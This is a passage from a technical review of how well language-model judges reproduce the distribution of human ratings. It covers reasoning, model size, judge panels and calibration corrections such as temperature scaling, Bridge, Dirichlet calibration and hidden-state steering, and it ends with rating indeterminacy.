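Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that larger models' ratings also vary too little. For each of 210 items, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops dying after a drought. Eight reasoning models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each rated every item 30 times. People's ratings were more spread out than Gemini 3's on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's did.

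The models also rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. Measured by Wasserstein distance, their ratings were closest to people's on events that most people found very likely or very unlikely, and furthest on the items in between. A second group of people, who rated 30 of the same items, matched the first group about equally well across the whole scale.

The low variation is partly a result of how the ratings were collected. Each run asked the model for its own estimate, and a consistent model would give about the same estimate each time, whereas the human ratings came from thirty different people. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem, because some models produced endless random tokens before they reached human levels of variation. Asking models to answer as different personas also had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested separately, gave almost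 the same number every time. Repeated runs less easily explain why models avoid middling ratings, because that pattern concerns the ratings themselves.

A fairer test is to ask the model to predict how people will split. Lail did this with GPT-5.6 Terra in August 2026, on the 3,113 ChaosNLI items with three possible labels. Its predictions had an average Manhattan distance of 0.458 from the human shares, while two groups of 50 raters differed by only 0.158. The model's average confidence in these predictions was 90 out of 100, and its confidence had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with the actual error. The model was therefore overconfident about its predictions, which is different from predicting too little disagreement.

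Models can also be too hesitant. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with three annotators on questions that have two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose the third option while the annotator took a side. Offering that option probably encourages this, although Kamath and colleagues' models avoided the middle of their scale. A model may also choose "hard to say" when all three annotators take the same side, so the choice is not a prediction that people will disagree.

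### The effect of reasoning

Ni and colleagues also used their hate speech, emotion and chatbot data to test whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement. Their 60 set-ups combine five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without five worked examples, and stated or sampled probabilities. Each item had at least four human ratings.

The three kinds of reasoning came from two types of model. Chat models, which developers train on human preferences, answered either directly or after a prompt to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The reasoning models came from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which is trained with rewards for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as maths and code. Each reasoning model was paired with a chat model built on the same base model.

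When the chat models stated probabilities, chain-of-thought prompting brought them closer to the human shares in 72% of 50 matched comparisons on randomly drawn items. The reasoning models beat the chat models in 62% of comparisons on those items, but in only 18% on a separate set of 200 contested items per dataset. An item was contested if at least two raters disagreed with the majority and the minority's share was between a third and a half. The harm from training on checkable answers therefore appeared on contested items but not on randomly drawn ones.

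The average distances on contested items differ less than you would expect from the 18%. The table gives the distance between the stated probability and the human share, averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes.

| Contested items | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, chain-of-thought | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

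Without worked examples, the reasoning models did worse than chat models that used chain-of-thought but slightly better than chat models that answered directly. With examples, the reasoning models did worst of the three.

A judge that always outputs 0.5 would have a lower error than all six averages. The human shares on contested items lie between one third and two thirds, so its error could never exceed 0.167. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human ratings, may have done something similar. On contested pairs of chatbot replies, its average error was 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best unmodified model. But on random pairs, the correlation between its predicted disagreement and the actual disagreement was 0.003.

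Choosing items by their observed split also makes a good judge look overconfident. If 80% of people would say yes to an item, a panel of five will still split three to two 26% of the time. The item then enters the contested set with a recorded share of 0.4 or 0.6, and a judge that correctly says 0.8 gets an error of at least 0.2. So the contested set mainly tests whether a judge avoids extreme probabilities. Reasoning models avoided them less than chat models with chain-of-thought did, but some of the reasoning models' apparent error may come from how the researchers selected the items.

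Whether reasoning models or chat models predict the majority label better can depend on how the prediction is read out. The reasoning models did better in 36% of comparisons when the models wrote out a probability, and in 62.5% when the researchers counted sampled answers instead. Ni and colleagues suggest that asking for the most likely label suits training on checkable problems because the question has one definite answer. They also read the reasoning on 40 posts where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning relied on all annotators applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's reasoning included their different backgrounds.

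Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran seven open reasoning models on the three parts of ChaosNLI and measured the token probabilities of the answer before and after the model reasoned. Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution fell in 19 of 21 cases, for example from 0.095 to 0.077 for gpt-oss-20b on the MNLI part. Five of the seven models became less accurate on MNLI after reasoning, but four of those five still moved closer to the human distribution.

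They then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. On MNLI, the source of the reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in Jensen-Shannon divergence. The model that read the reasoning explained 83% of the variation in divergence. So the reasoning text almost entirely determines which label gets the highest probability, while the probabilities of the other labels depend mostly on the model reading it. Many chains of reasoning end by stating a conclusion, which may be why their effect on the top label jumps at the last step.

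These findings can both be true because the two studies make different comparisons. Chen, Hull and colleagues compare a reasoning model with the same model cut off before it reasons, while Ni and colleagues compare a reasoning model with a different model. A reasoning model could benefit from its own reasoning and still predict disagreement worse than a chat model. The studies also differ in task, question and read-out method, and neither makes both comparisons on the same models.

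More reasoning had little effect in the two studies that tested it. Ni and colleagues extended models' reasoning by replacing the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", but this rarely produced a significant improvement. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 items and found no significant change in any model's median rating. All of this evidence on reasoning comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to newer judge models.

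### The effect of model size

Increasing model size improves prediction of the majority label more consistently than prediction of how people split. Ni and colleagues compared models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters in 30 combinations of dataset, prompt and reasoning type. The score for predicting the majority label tended to rise with size in 87% of combinations. The distance between predicted and human label shares tended to shrink with size in 70% of combinations on random items and 57% on contested items. For negative emotions, larger models tended to be further from the human shares.

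A small model trained on human ratings can beat much larger unmodified ones. On randomly drawn posts from the hate speech data, a trained DeBERTa-V3 had an average distance of 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best unmodified model of any size. The emotion study's results are consistent with this, but its comparison of Qwen3-8B with the two commercial models is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models came from different developers and Qwen3-8B's low divergence is partly due to its cautious answers.

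The 2026 studies with newer commercial models don't vary model size while holding everything else about the model constant, so the systematic evidence on size comes from the open models that Ni and colleagues tested, such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1.

### Panels of judges

If one judge varies too little, an obvious remedy is to combine several. A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. He counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority label of the 100 raters. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

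k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Human raters on the same three sets were together worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

Agreement among the nine judges is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if they erred independently. All nine gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer differed from the human majority on 9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

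Kohli's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models gave similar results. Li, Yu and Li tested a panel of 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on ChaosNLI. Each model's vote was a one-word answer generated at temperature 0.

| | MNLI | SNLI | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Kohli's panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy, best of the nine judges | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
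| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective votes, 32 judges | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Human raters with the same squared error as 32 judges | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Kohli picked the best judge on the same items he used to score it, which slightly favours that judge. The 6.5-point gap on SNLI is too large for this to be its main cause.

The last row measures how well the panel recovers the human distribution, not how often it finds the majority label. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. They also ran a different panel of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments, which a median of 67 people had rated for toxicity, and found that panel equivalent to 1.5 human raters.

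One-word answers limit how well a panel can score, even if every judge picks the label most human raters chose, because the votes are then unanimous and don't show how much the raters disagree. In the running example, such a panel would have an average squared error of 0.15 and be worth 2.3 raters. Low figures like those in the table therefore result partly from asking each judge for a verdict instead of a distribution.

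The Manhattan distance between two groups' shares shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so if two groups of 50 differ by 0.158, the shares from three raters should differ from those of 50 by about 0.47. GPT-5.6 Terra's distance in Lail's study was 0.458, so one stated prediction is worth about three raters. Lail's regression equated each prediction with about five labels. A single judge that predicts the split thus does about as well as 32 judges that each cast one vote, which suggests how much the question put to a judge matters. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different distances and samples of items.

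Choosing a panel's judges carefully can help more than adding judges. On MNLI, the five most accurate of the 32 judges were worth 2.1 raters. Replacing two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised this to 2.5, more than all 32 judges together, and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Li, Yu and Li chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

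Other studies find that pooling models brings their answers closer to people's but doesn't make them disagree the way people do. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same instructions that human annotators had received for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They treated each generated answer as one participant and created variation by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of model from one family, and pooling different models. Pooled models could produce label distributions similar to those of people, but they had their own unusual judgments and patterns of disagreement. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, pooling all eight models brought the ratings closer to people's, but a second group of people came closer still.

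A panel of models can miss a view that a human rater holds. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares 26 models with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave scores of about 1 to 2, while the other two gave about 6 to 8. The models did not divide in the same way, and even the model closest to the strict examiner did not consistently score in that examiner's range. Three examiners are too few to show how common the strict view is, but if it is common, averaging these models' scores would not reveal it.

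## What changes when a judge is corrected

Correcting a judge changes its probabilities but not the items or the human ratings, so any change in the measures comes from the probabilities. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every yes/no probability q, ln(q / (1 − q)), by one fitted number. A slightly more flexible correction also adds a constant, which moves every prediction toward yes or toward no. The table shows the results of both corrections for two judges from the running example, using the numbers that minimize log loss on an unlimited supply of individual labels.

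| | Accuracy against the true majority | Calibration error, individual labels | Calibration error, true majority | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident judge | 100% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.631 |
| + temperature | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| + temperature and constant | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Near judge | 75% | 0.0675 | 0.32 | 0.013 |
| + temperature | 75% | 0.035 | 0.29 | 0.008 |
| + temperature and constant | 100% | 0.038 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

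Correcting the overconfident judge takes a temperature of 4.18, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.75. The judge's KL divergence falls by 94%, but its accuracy stays the same because dividing log-odds by a positive temperature never moves a probability across one half. The correction makes the judge's calibration look perfect against individual labels but worse against the majority label.

For the near judge, the constant raises the probability for item C to 0.525, just above one half. This raises accuracy by 25 points but lowers KL divergence by only 0.003 more than temperature alone did. Neither correction helps the constant judge, whose single probability already equals the overall share of yes ratings.

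### Temperature scaling on two real judges

Li and colleagues used two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge which of two responses was better, and tried temperature scaling on both. The ten votes on each of the 1,000 test pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing personas, most often an everyday user, rather than from people. In the table, squared error compares the judge's probability for one response with that response's share of the votes. Calibration error uses the majority vote as its reference label.

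| | Agreement with the majority | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, token probabilities | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.807 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Gemma, supervised fine-tuning | 0.831 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 0.871 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.738 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.740 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
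| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.826 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

On Gemma, temperature scaling cut squared error by 28% and calibration error by 36%, and left agreement unchanged at 0.8074. Pairs with the same probability before scaling still have the same probability after it, so the whole drop in squared error comes from the calibration part of that error. On Qwen, agreement rose by two pairs in a thousand. Temperature scaling can't cause that by itself, so rounding or near-ties probably did.

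The same experiment reveals a weakness in a popular test for order bias. Li and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, with the responses swapped, and measured how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 1. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's average deviation from 0.191 to 0.124, but its verdict stayed the same after the swap on 79.6% of pairs both before and after scaling. Moving every probability toward one half automatically shrinks the deviation, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would have none.

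Contextual calibration shifts a judge's predictions without using any human labels. It gives the judge a meaningless input such as "N/A", treats any preference in the response as bias, and divides that preference out of the judge's other answers. Qwen's agreement rose to 0.763, but Gemma's fell to 0.775 and its squared error rose to 0.138. A shift can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and an evaluator without labels cannot tell in advance which it will do.

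The labels used to fit a temperature also matter, as Tao and colleagues found on ChaosNLI. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, repeated this comparison with small text classifiers. For DistilBERT on the SNLI part, a temperature fitted to majority labels gave a calibration error of 0.091 against the majority and a squared error of 0.184 from the human shares. Fitting the temperature to the human shares instead raised the calibration error to 0.130 but lowered the squared error to 0.140.

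Dogah attributes the difference to the labels, but the two temperatures also came from different items. He fitted the first on ordinary validation data and the second on half of the ChaosNLI items, whose makers had selected them for disagreement. On the MNLI part, the second temperature cut DistilBERT's calibration error from 0.241 to 0.041 even against majority labels, which the labels alone can hardly explain. An evaluator should fit the temperature on the right labels and on items like those the judge will score.

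### Training a judge to state the share

Li and colleagues also retrained both models, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to end its answer with the observed share of ten votes. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a probability p that response B was better and received a reward based on a single vote y, which was 1 for B and 0 for A:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

The reward is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average by stating the true share of voters who prefer B, even though it sees at most one vote per pair. If that share is 70%, stating 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while stating 1 gets 0.70. An answer without a readable probability gets a reward of 0.

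Reinforcement learning with this reward gave both models their lowest squared error and highest agreement. Temperature scaling had not changed agreement, so the improvement here suggests that the judge had learned something about the responses. Replacing the reward with a logarithmic one gave worse results on both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since the logarithmic reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

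On Gemma, temperature scaling, which fits one number, had lower squared error and calibration error than supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 votes. This contradicts the paper's claim that its fine-tuning methods consistently beat the simpler corrections on every metric. Reinforcement learning matched the vote shares more closely than temperature scaling did, but temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error of all the methods tested on Gemma, partly because the scoring used the majority label.

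The evidence from real people is more limited. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 pairs that three experts each rated, the Gemma judge trained with the squared-error reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Without a result for the untrained Gemma, we can't tell how much the training helped. Agreement with the majority also doesn't test the judge's probabilities. A second test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people preferred the older of two chatbots 43.4% of the time. The trained Qwen judges came closer to that figure than the untrained ones, and the best of them predicted 36.6%. But a judge can match this pooled average and still be wrong about individual pairs.

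### Bridge: a shared score and separate cutoffs

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labels and access to the model's weights. Maia Polo and colleagues designed Bridge for evaluators who have neither. Bridge assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality of an item but convert it into ratings differently.

Bridge gives each item a human score Z, which can be any number, and divides the number line with cutoffs α₁ < α₂ < … that are the same for every item. The probability that a person gives a rating of k or lower is

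P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αₖ − Z))

Statisticians call this an ordered logistic model. With cutoffs at −3, −1.5, 0 and 2, an item with a score of 1 gets a 4 from 46% of people and a 5 from 27%. An item with a score of 2 gets a 4 from 38% and a 5 from 50%. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own score for each item:

judge score = β × human score + γ × features

The features are properties of the response that might affect the judge and people differently, such as its length. Nobody observes either score, so Bridge recovers them in steps:

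1. Get the judge's probability for every rating of every item.
2. Find the judge scores and judge cutoffs that reproduce those probabilities as closely as possible.
3. Solve the equation above for the human score, which gives (judge score − γ × features) / β.
4. Choose β, γ and the human cutoffs that give the recorded human labels the highest probability.
5. For a new item, compute the judge score, convert it to a human score and read off the predicted human distribution.

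On a yes/no question without features, the judge score is the log-odds of the judge's probability. Bridge then becomes the correction from the first table, with β as the temperature and the human cutoff as the constant. The constant allows Bridge to change accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

The experiments covered six judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and two open models built for judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. The data came from BigGen Bench, where people rated 2,780 responses to 695 prompts on a five-point scale, and from a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The researchers fitted Bridge without features to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels, using ten random samples of each size, and tested each fit on other items.

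Averaged over the six judges, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration error and cross-entropy on both datasets. Ordinary logistic regression, which predicts the human label from the judge's probabilities without assuming a shared score, also beat the uncorrected judges, but it never did better than Bridge and did clearly worse on BigGen Bench. A likely reason is that, on a five-point scale, an unrestricted logistic regression has to estimate 24 numbers, which is hard to do well from 20 labels, while Bridge without features estimates only five. Because the results are averages, they don't show whether every judge improved.

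In a separate analysis, Maia Polo and colleagues added features to the correction, which they made by grouping 47 properties of the responses. On both datasets, all six judges valued long responses less than people did, although earlier researchers had usually criticised judges for favouring length. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave too little credit for creativity and too much for bold text. Adding the features lowered cross-entropy further on both datasets, but improved accuracy mainly on Chatbot Arena. A correction with features can distinguish two responses that got the same probabilities from the judge, while one based only on the judge's output cannot. Still, most of the total improvement came from the correction without features.

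The main limitation stated in the Bridge paper is that the assumed model may be wrong. In a simulation where the judge's score depended on the features in a curved way, the average error in the predicted human probabilities rose from 0.002 with no curvature to 0.045 with moderate curvature and 0.117 with extreme curvature. According to the paper, finding useful features may also take expert knowledge, and the estimated preferences are associations, not causes. Because Bridge gives each item one score, it can't use one set of cutoffs to represent both a joke that everyone rates 3 and a joke that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5.

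Changing the prompt can also correct a judge. Maia Polo and colleagues put up to 80 human-rated examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and saw only slight gains, though they tested this on a single split of the data. Asking the judge to state its confidence, instead of using token probabilities, had a larger effect in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), improving calibration across three benchmarks. Flagship models released since 2025 kept their accuracy under the new prompt, but older models lost some, so the change could look good or bad depending on the model and the measure.

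### Training on KL divergence

If KL divergence is the score that matters, the obvious correction is to train on it directly. Chen and colleagues do this in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*. They update the judge's weights to reduce a weighted sum of two losses. With the weight they settled on for their later tests, the loss for one item is

0.8 × KL(π′ ‖ q) − 0.2 × ln q(majority label)

The second term rewards probability on the majority label to keep training stable. In the first term, π′ is a deliberately altered version of the observed human distribution. Before each update, the method searches near the observed shares for the distribution that the judge currently fits worst, and trains on that one to keep the judge from learning chance features of a small panel's votes. The search extends to a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from the observed shares. If one rater in a panel of five changed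 their vote, the shares would move by 0.28, so the judge is trained to handle errors of almost one vote.

The table gives results for two datasets, each with five raters per item. The first four rows are unmodified models.

| | SNLI accuracy | SNLI KL | MNLI accuracy | MNLI KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 2.13 | 84.9% | 1.88 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 1.75 | 84.2% | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1% | 2.08 | 83.5% | 1.77 |
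| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 0.90 | 70.5% | 0.67 |
| Qwen, trained on majority labels | 92.6% | 0.72 | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Qwen, trained on distributions | 93.0% | 0.31 | 89.0% | 0.23 |

Among the unmodified models on SNLI, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate but had the highest KL divergence from the human distributions, while Llama was the least accurate by 18 points and had the lowest divergence. Llama also had the lowest accuracy and the lowest KL divergence on MNLI and MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models match human distributions better, which holds for GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o-mini but not for Llama.

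The last two rows show the effect on KL divergence. On MNLI, training on label distributions instead of majority labels cut KL divergence from 0.74 to 0.23 but hardly changed accuracy. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the judge trained on distributions.

Removing the KL term had the largest effect on MNLI, raising Qwen's KL divergence back to 0.78. Removing the altered targets had little effect there, leaving it at 0.25, but on SummEval those targets lowered it from 0.64 to 0.52. Removing the majority-label term made no difference on MNLI. The experiments did not include temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement could have come from fitting a single parameter.

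### How much of a KL value comes from tiny probabilities

A judge that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would have a KL divergence of at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and the unmodified Qwen all scored well above that on SNLI. Their accuracy was between 83% and 87%, so the high divergence must come mostly from how little probability they gave to the labels they did not choose.

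This effect can be strong. The MNLI panels in Elangovan and colleagues' data were 58% unanimous, 25% split four to one and 16% more divided. By a rough calculation that treats the last group as three-to-two splits, a judge that always picks the majority label and gives each of the other labels a probability of 0.000001 has an average KL divergence of about 1.34. Raising that probability to 0.01 lowers the average to 0.31, not far above the 0.23 of the judge that Chen and colleagues trained on distributions, but leaves the judge's verdicts and perfect accuracy unchanged.

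Chen and colleagues read only the five most probable tokens, and the published values don't show what probability they assigned to a label outside those five. The 2.13 for GPT-4o-mini may depend heavily on that choice. Readers can reasonably conclude that the unmodified models are overconfident, but not that one is twice as far from the human raters as another.

The panels of five have a smaller effect, adding roughly 0.1 nats to the KL divergence on an item where people use two of the labels. This bias doesn't affect the drop from 0.74 to 0.23, but a good part of the remaining 0.23 may be noise from the panels. The problem is worse for MT-Bench, where some comparisons have a single human label, so the trained judge's 0.68 there is a poor measure of its distance from the human distribution.

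### Corrections that use only the output

Temperature scaling is the simplest of many corrections that transform a judge's probabilities without changing its weights. Lyu and colleagues compared several of them on 14 sets of human ratings, including summaries, dialogue, chatbot helpfulness and ChaosNLI. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and scored its probabilities by their Jensen-Shannon distance from the observed human shares, averaged over the 14 sets.

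| Correction | Average Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to human shares | 0.476 |
| NAPHA | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, with log probabilities | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning with the method of Chen and colleagues | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration, the best of the output corrections, is a logistic regression on the logarithms of the judge's probabilities. It can raise or lower the probability of each rating separately, while temperature scaling only flattens or sharpens the whole distribution. The difference was greatest on the consistency ratings from SummEval, where temperature scaling reduced the distance from 0.772 to 0.622 and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.209. When a judge's most probable rating is wrong on most items, the correction has to move probability to other ratings, and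 flattening moves very little. On ChaosNLI, the two corrections gave almost equal distances, 0.220 and 0.214, so overconfidence was probably the main fault there. On one sentiment dataset, temperature scaling made the match slightly worse.

Steindl and colleagues proposed NAPHA in 2026 to fit a judge's output to the distribution of human ratings for each item. Lyu and colleagues describe it as taking entropy into account, so the correction can depend on how uncertain the judge is. In their tests, NAPHA beat temperature scaling on average but not Dirichlet calibration. These results come from a competing team's implementation, so they may understate how well NAPHA can perform.

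Inoshita and colleagues also compared output corrections, using the emotion labels on 2,000 online comments. Isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing curve that maps the judge's share for each emotion to the human share. It reduced Jensen-Shannon divergence the most for all four models and improved the correlation with human entropy. Subtracting each model's average excess for each emotion lowered the divergence by 9.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but could increase it for Qwen3-8B, whose errors were less one-sided. Even the best corrected model did much worse than the small classifier trained on the human labels.

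### Matching pooled scores

Some corrections don't try to match people item by item. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, match the overall distribution of a judge's ratings to the overall distribution of human ratings. If F_J(k) is the share of the judge's ratings at k or lower, and F_H is the same for people, a rating j becomes

new rating = the lowest k for which F_H(k) ≥ F_J(j)

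Suppose a judge gives 20% of replies a 3, 30% a 4 and 50% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 30% a 3 and 50% a 4. The method changes the judge's 3s to 2s, its 4s to 3s and its 5s to 4s, so the two sets of percentages match exactly. The method can update its running totals after every new human rating, which suits a team that collects ratings gradually.

Fourteen of 17 corrections significantly improved on the raw ratings in tests on five datasets with five-point scales, with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. Quantile matching had the best overall rank and the closest match between pooled distributions, measured by Wasserstein distance. But the typical rank correlation between the judges' ratings and people's was 0.494 both before and after correction. The corrections fixed how generously the judges used the scale but left their ordering of the replies about as good as before.

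Matching the pooled distribution of human ratings does little to ensure that a judge is accurate on individual items. The shuffled judge from the running example already has the right pooled distribution, so quantile matching would not change it, and its item-level KL divergence would stay at 0.638. The method also doesn't fix overconfidence. Subasic and colleagues describe a version for judges that assign a probability to each rating. It keeps every probability the same and changes only the rating attached to it, so a judge that is 99% sure of a 5 would become 99% sure of a 4. The method is therefore better suited to reporting average ratings than to predicting how people will split over one reply.

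### Correcting the judge's internal state

A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, one list for each word or word piece at each layer. These hidden states can hold more information about a reply than the final rating probabilities do. Lyu and colleagues use them in Human-Residual Steering. At one layer, their method adds a small correction to the hidden state h of item x:

h′ = h + V × a(x)

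V holds a few directions that are the same for every item, and a(x) sets how far to move along each one for this item. A linear formula computes a(x) from the hidden state and the judge's original rating scores. The rest of the model then runs as usual and produces new probabilities. Training adjusts only V and the linear formula, using individual human ratings and a proper scoring rule.

The researchers first checked whether such a correction could work by choosing the best change for each test item using that item's human ratings. This reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.179, or to 0.241 when the changes were restricted to eight shared directions. This procedure cannot be used on new items because it needs their human ratings, but the result shows that most of the mismatch was correctable at a single layer. Without the test items' ratings, the trained method reached 0.352 and did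 better than every output correction on 13 of the 14 datasets. Across four judges, it beat the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though the researchers picked that output correction separately for each dataset by its test score.

Dirichlet calibration had already achieved 88% of this improvement using the judge's output alone, so an evaluator without access to the weights can get most of it. Steering the hidden states had a clearer benefit for the ordering of items. It raised the average rank correlation with people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579 on the 11 datasets with ordered scales, while the best competing method that kept the weights fixed reached 0.474. Subasic and colleagues' output corrections had produced no such gain.

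Fine-tuning with the KL loss still did better, at 0.338. Lyu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but this still meant adjusting 10.1 million numbers, compared with about 115,000 for steering. The gap is only 0.014, and a proper score might reverse the order, because the Jensen-Shannon distance can favour distributions that are too narrow when few people rate each item.

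The corrected judge was also more useful for estimating averages. On two datasets, Lyu and colleagues combined the judge's predictions for all items with human ratings for 10% of them. With the corrected judge, the estimates were as precise as if people had supplied 38% to 39% more ratings. The uncorrected judge improved precision only slightly and sometimes reduced it.

Steering requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial providers generally don't give. It also needs human ratings for each criterion, since a correction learned on one dataset transferred poorly to others. When there were few ratings to learn from, steering's advantage was mixed. Lyu and colleagues report that it made some accurate predictions worse. An average over a dataset can hide such losses, so an evaluator should compare the corrected and uncorrected judges item by item before switching to the corrected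 one.

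## When the recorded ratings are a poor target

Accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence all compare a judge with the recorded human ratings. A judge with a KL divergence of zero exactly matches the distribution of ratings that a particular group of raters gave under particular instructions. Those raters may have been careless or the wrong people to ask, or the form may not have let them give their full answer.

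### Raters who accept more than one rating

Suppose raters have to say whether the comment "Nice one, genius" is toxic without knowing who is talking. It would be an insult between strangers but a joke between friends, so a single rater can find both yes and no reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy.

Most rating forms use forced-choice elicitation, in which the rater must select exactly one rating. In response-set elicitation, the rater selects every rating that could reasonably apply, and these ratings are the rater's response set.

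Suppose 40% of raters find only yes reasonable, 20% find only no reasonable, and 40% accept both but pick no when they have to choose. A forced-choice form records 40% yes and 60% no. A response-set form records that 80% accept yes and 60% accept no, with the total exceeding 100% because some raters accept both. A filter that blocks comments when the yes rate is above one half would let this comment through using the forced-choice rate but block it using the response-set rate. A judge that gives yes a probability of 0.4 has a KL divergence of zero from the forced-choice ratings, so its score does not reflect this discrepancy.

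Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not help, because a population in which 40% accept only yes and 60% accept only no would produce the same record. What separates the two populations is the share of people who picked no but would also have accepted yes. If β is that share,

share who accept yes = recorded share of yes + β × recorded share of no

In the example β is 2/3, which gives 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. The filter's decision already changes when β reaches 1/6.

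### From a rater's view to a recorded rating

Guerdan and colleagues describe the recorded distribution as the product of three things:

recorded distribution = F × E × θ

- θ is the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they rated carefully. Real differences in interpretation belong here.
- E is the probability that a rater who holds one response set reports another by mistake.
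- F is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each rating when the form allows only one.

If nobody makes mistakes, E changes nothing. For the comment above, F is:

| Rating picked | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the shares 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 gives 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no.

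The paper proves that, even without rater error, the recorded distribution determines θ only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no rater has more than one acceptable option on the form. A yes/no question can meet this condition by adding a third option, "both are reasonable". The condition is harder to meet on longer scales, because five ratings allow 31 response sets and a forced-choice form records only five shares.

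The formula assumes that raters who hold the same response set for an item make mistakes and break ties at the same rates. This assumption would fail if, for example, trained moderators chose "toxic" when in doubt and ordinary users chose "not toxic".

### A judge that shares people's views can score badly

An AI judge that accepts both yes and no as reasonable must also choose one, and it may not choose the way people do. Suppose two judges rate the same comment. The like-minded judge accepts each answer exactly as often as people do, and accepts both as often too, but picks yes whenever it accepts both. The one-answer judge accepts only yes in 40% of its runs and only no in the other 60%, so it never accepts both.

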